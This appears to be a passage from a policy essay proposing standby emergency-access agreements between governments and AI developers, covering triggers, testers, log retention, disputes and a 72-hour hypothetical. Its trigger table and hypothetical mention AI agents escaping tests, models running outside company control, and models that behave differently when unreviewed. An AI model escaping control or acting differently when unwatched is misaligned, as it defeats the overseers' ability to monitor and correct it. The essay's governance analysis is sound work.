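Even with a binding contract, the parties argued for five months about how hard AstraZeneca had to try. A developer that promised "reasonable access" could have the same argument with a government while its model kept running. AstraZeneca had also warranted that it had no conflicting obligations, yet the judge found that its commitments to Britain conflicted with those to the EU. An American developer with agreements with both the US and British governments could easily end up in the same position.

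### The trigger and who declares it

Chatham House has proposed "off-the-shelf" or "dormant" arrangements for AI crises, so that nobody has to negotiate from scratch when time is short. The hardest part to write is the condition that activates them. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should start an emergency response. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests that developers announce their tests, the results that would trigger a heightened response, and the security measures they would then take.

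An AI agreement could combine thresholds of this kind with the air fleet's three stages. The table shows one possible version, with illustrative numbers.

| Level | Trigger | Who declares it | What officials may examine | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A model does more than half of the company's research, or an agent escapes from a test | The company, within 12 hours of finding out, or a named official with written evidence | A briefing, the incident record and a list of where the model is running | 7 days |
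| Inspection | The briefing leaves a serious danger unresolved, or the company misses a deadline | The head of the testing body and an official from another agency | The safeguards-off model, records of internal use, and staff in interviews | 14 days, renewable once |
| Emergency | A model is running outside the company's control, or someone has stolen the weights | A cabinet member, who must tell Congress within 48 hours | Everything above, plus compute logs and the model's activations | 30 days, renewable only by an independent panel |

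If only the company could declare a trigger, it might wait until after a launch, while an official acting alone might declare one after a single alarming phone call. Requiring two signatures for an inspection would follow the air fleet's rule, under which the commander needs the defense secretary's approval. The officials who sign should hold posts that Congress created, so the American testing center would first need its own statute.

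Government agencies also need to know which of them is in charge. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) warned that the federal government might have only days or weeks to respond and suggested that agencies agree on their roles beforehand, for example in memoranda with each other. They would have to decide whether a developer calls the testing center or the National Security Agency in an emergency.

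### People, place and records

The European Commission's vaccine contract with AstraZeneca is a partial model for choosing the people involved. Each side appointed one person to manage contact and could replace that person with seven days' notice. If the Commission wanted an outside expert to see certain manufacturing data, it had to name the expert in advance and choose another if AstraZeneca gave a reasonable justification for objecting. An AI agreement could list perhaps a dozen testers with security clearances and have the company raise any objections when it signs. The vaccine contract's contact managers could not make final decisions, but in an AI emergency each contact would need the authority to give testers an account or let them into a building.

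Most tests should run on the company's machines, with officials choosing the tests and the company's engineers operating the model, much as airlines fly their own planes on military missions. *AI Emergency Preparedness* suggested that the government could require companies to keep the weights of models able to automate AI development in a data centre with no outside connections. Testers would then have to work inside that building, so the agreement should reserve a room and equipment there.

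Unlike the June order, a standby agreement needs to set minimums for access as well as limits. For example, it could guarantee officials access within 24 hours of a declaration and at least ten working days with the model if they want them.

The duty to preserve logs should begin as soon as the company suspects a trigger, even if no one has declared one. The company should also save the exact version of the model involved, because retraining could remove the behaviour that testers need to study. Detailed agent logs need to be kept routinely, before any suspicion arises, and six months would be a safer minimum than 30 days. The Medicare intrusion went unnoticed for at least 44 days, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the record before anyone looked for it.

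### Secrecy and limits on use

The text of the agreement should be public, apart from classified thresholds and the names of testers. In July 2024 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had not sufficiently explained how disclosing the definition of "best reasonable efforts" in some vaccine contracts would harm the companies (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024). Publishing the equivalent definitions in an AI agreement would let outsiders see what a company had promised without revealing how its model works. The government could also publish the number of activations each year.

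Officials should use what they learn only to assess and respond to the danger that triggered access. That would rule out passing it to another developer, or to procurement staff in a dispute with the company. The agreement could also require testers to report any software flaw a model finds, to stop an intelligence agency from keeping it secret. Reports would go to the clearinghouse that the June order, as published in the Federal Register, directed the Treasury to form for finding and repairing vulnerabilities.

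Prosecution is harder to settle. Fear of it discourages companies from speaking freely, but full immunity would let a company escape punishment for a crime by reporting it to the testers. A reasonable compromise would bar agencies from using the company's notice as evidence but let them obtain the same facts by other legal means.

### Payment, disputes, drills and expiry

A standby agreement would have to settle who pays for the chips. A test that used 1,000 chips around the clock for 14 days would cost about $1 million, assuming a price of $3 per chip-hour. That is a tenth of the American testing center's annual budget, so the center would need a separate emergency fund. Paying the company's costs would remove one reason to resist but wouldn't give it much reason to join. Offering it classified information about attempts to steal its models, or free help with its defences, might. Giving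 participants preference for government contracts works for airlines but seems riskier here, because the Pentagon has already used its purchasing power to punish Anthropic over contract terms.

The agreement needs a faster way to handle disputes than the one used in Brussels. An arbitrator with a security clearance could rule within 24 hours, while the company gives access to everything not in dispute. The parties could also agree in advance on a daily sum for delay, so that a judge would not have to set a penalty months later.

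Drills would show whether any of this works. *AI Emergency Preparedness* recommended war games for specific threats, and the Air Force has held readiness exercises for the reserve fleet. In one exercise in November 2017, airmen had to pack almost 1,250 sets of protective equipment and ship them to two locations. In the AI equivalent, officials would declare a mock trigger twice a year without warning and time how long a tester took to get a working login and send the model a first query.

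The agreement could expire after 18 months unless both sides renewed it. Either side could leave earlier with 90 days' notice, but not during an activation. The duties to keep secrets and delete files would have to outlast the agreement.

### A hypothetical: 72 hours with an unreleased model

In a hypothetical example, an engineer at an American developer finishes reviewing the previous month's research at 6 pm on a Friday. The company ran 2,000 experiments, and an unreleased model appears to have designed, run and interpreted most of them. The staff who check the model's conclusions approved nearly every one within a minute. The model's successor is already in training. The company plans no release for at least six months, nothing has escaped and nobody has been hurt.

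| Time | Publicly known American terms | The standby agreement sketched here |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 6 pm (hour 0) | The company decides whether to tell anyone | The company stops deleting logs and saves a copy of the model |
| Saturday, 6 am (hour 12) | No known deadline for notice | The deadline for calling the government's contact |
| Saturday, 6 pm (hour 24) | Officials may know nothing | After a briefing, two officials declare an inspection |
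| Sunday, 10 am (hour 40) | Testers can start only if the company invites them | Five testers begin work at the company |
| Monday, 6 pm (hour 72) | The company may still be deciding what to say | Officials have a preliminary report |

The known American terms fit this case poorly. Press accounts of the May agreements, such as MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review*, describe access before public release, but no release is in sight here. The June order's review is also tied to a planned release and to hacking ability. California would receive only a summary, some weeks later. If the developer were Anthropic, its June promises might cover such a model, but their exact terms are unpublished.

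A willing company could telephone officials on Friday night and show them everything without a standby agreement. An agreement would still save time, because the testers would already have clearances and the logs would have been kept. It would make the most difference at a company whose managers disagreed about whether to call, because it would already have settled the question. A company determined to hide the model could still do so, but it would be breaking a contract.

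By Monday evening the testers could have checked the engineer's main claim. If three of them split a random sample of 200 experiments and spent 15 minutes on each, they would need about 17 hours per person. If 140 of the experiments were mainly the model's work, the true share for the month would probably be between 64% and 76%. Meanwhile, the other two testers could try the model without safeguards and find out whether it behaves differently when nobody reviews its work.

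Officials would still not know how much faster the research was going. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a report from the Washington think tank IFP, found evidence of rapid progress towards full automation but less understanding of how much this would accelerate AI capabilities. The agreement also wouldn't let officials stop the successor's training. They could ask the company to pause or use whatever legal powers they had, and they would have much better information than they would get from a rival's telephone call.

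### Gaming, abuse and stale terms

Companies can game a threshold. If inspections begin when a model does half of the research, a developer could count as human work any experiment that a person approved, or stop measuring. The agreement could treat a missing measurement as a trigger and let officials check a random sample every quarter. It could also protect employees who contact the testers directly. These measures would make gaming harder, but much would still depend on the company's own records.

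Broader triggers are harder to game but cause more false alarms. If five developers each had two false alarms a year, and every alarm led to a 14-day inspection, a single team would spend 140 days a year on these inspections. Officials might ignore alarms, and companies would have good reason to leave the agreement.

Abuse is the more serious objection. A president who disliked a company's politics could have officials declare a trigger, occupy its engineers for weeks and look through its internal messages. Two signatures, an arbitrator and a report to Congress would restrain an administration that cared about appearances, but might not restrain others. Defenders can point out that the government took Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026 with no such agreement, arbitrator or time limit. But a ready-made procedure is easier to use than an improvised one, so officials might use it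 more often. The air fleet's three activations in 70 years are only mildly reassuring, because airlines seldom compete with the government for control of a technology.

The agreement could also become outdated before anyone needed it. A threshold based on this year's research tasks might be of little use after two new models. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) describes a widening gap between AI capabilities and the institutions that govern them. But waiting is also risky, and IFP warns that a political backlash could produce poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

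Some of the terms would rarely need updating. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that governments can define what they need for a response across many possible futures, even though they can't accurately compare the risks. Whatever the next emergency is, officials will want cleared testers, intact logs and a contact at the company they can reach. The thresholds may need to change more often, so they could go in an annex that both sides review every three months. The old thresholds would stay in force until both sides agreed on new ones, so that a company couldn't escape its obligations by prolonging the review.

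The air fleet has lasted since 1951 partly because officials keep changing its terms. To join the international part of the fleet, an airline had to commit at least 30% of its eligible passenger aircraft in 2014 and 40% by 2021.
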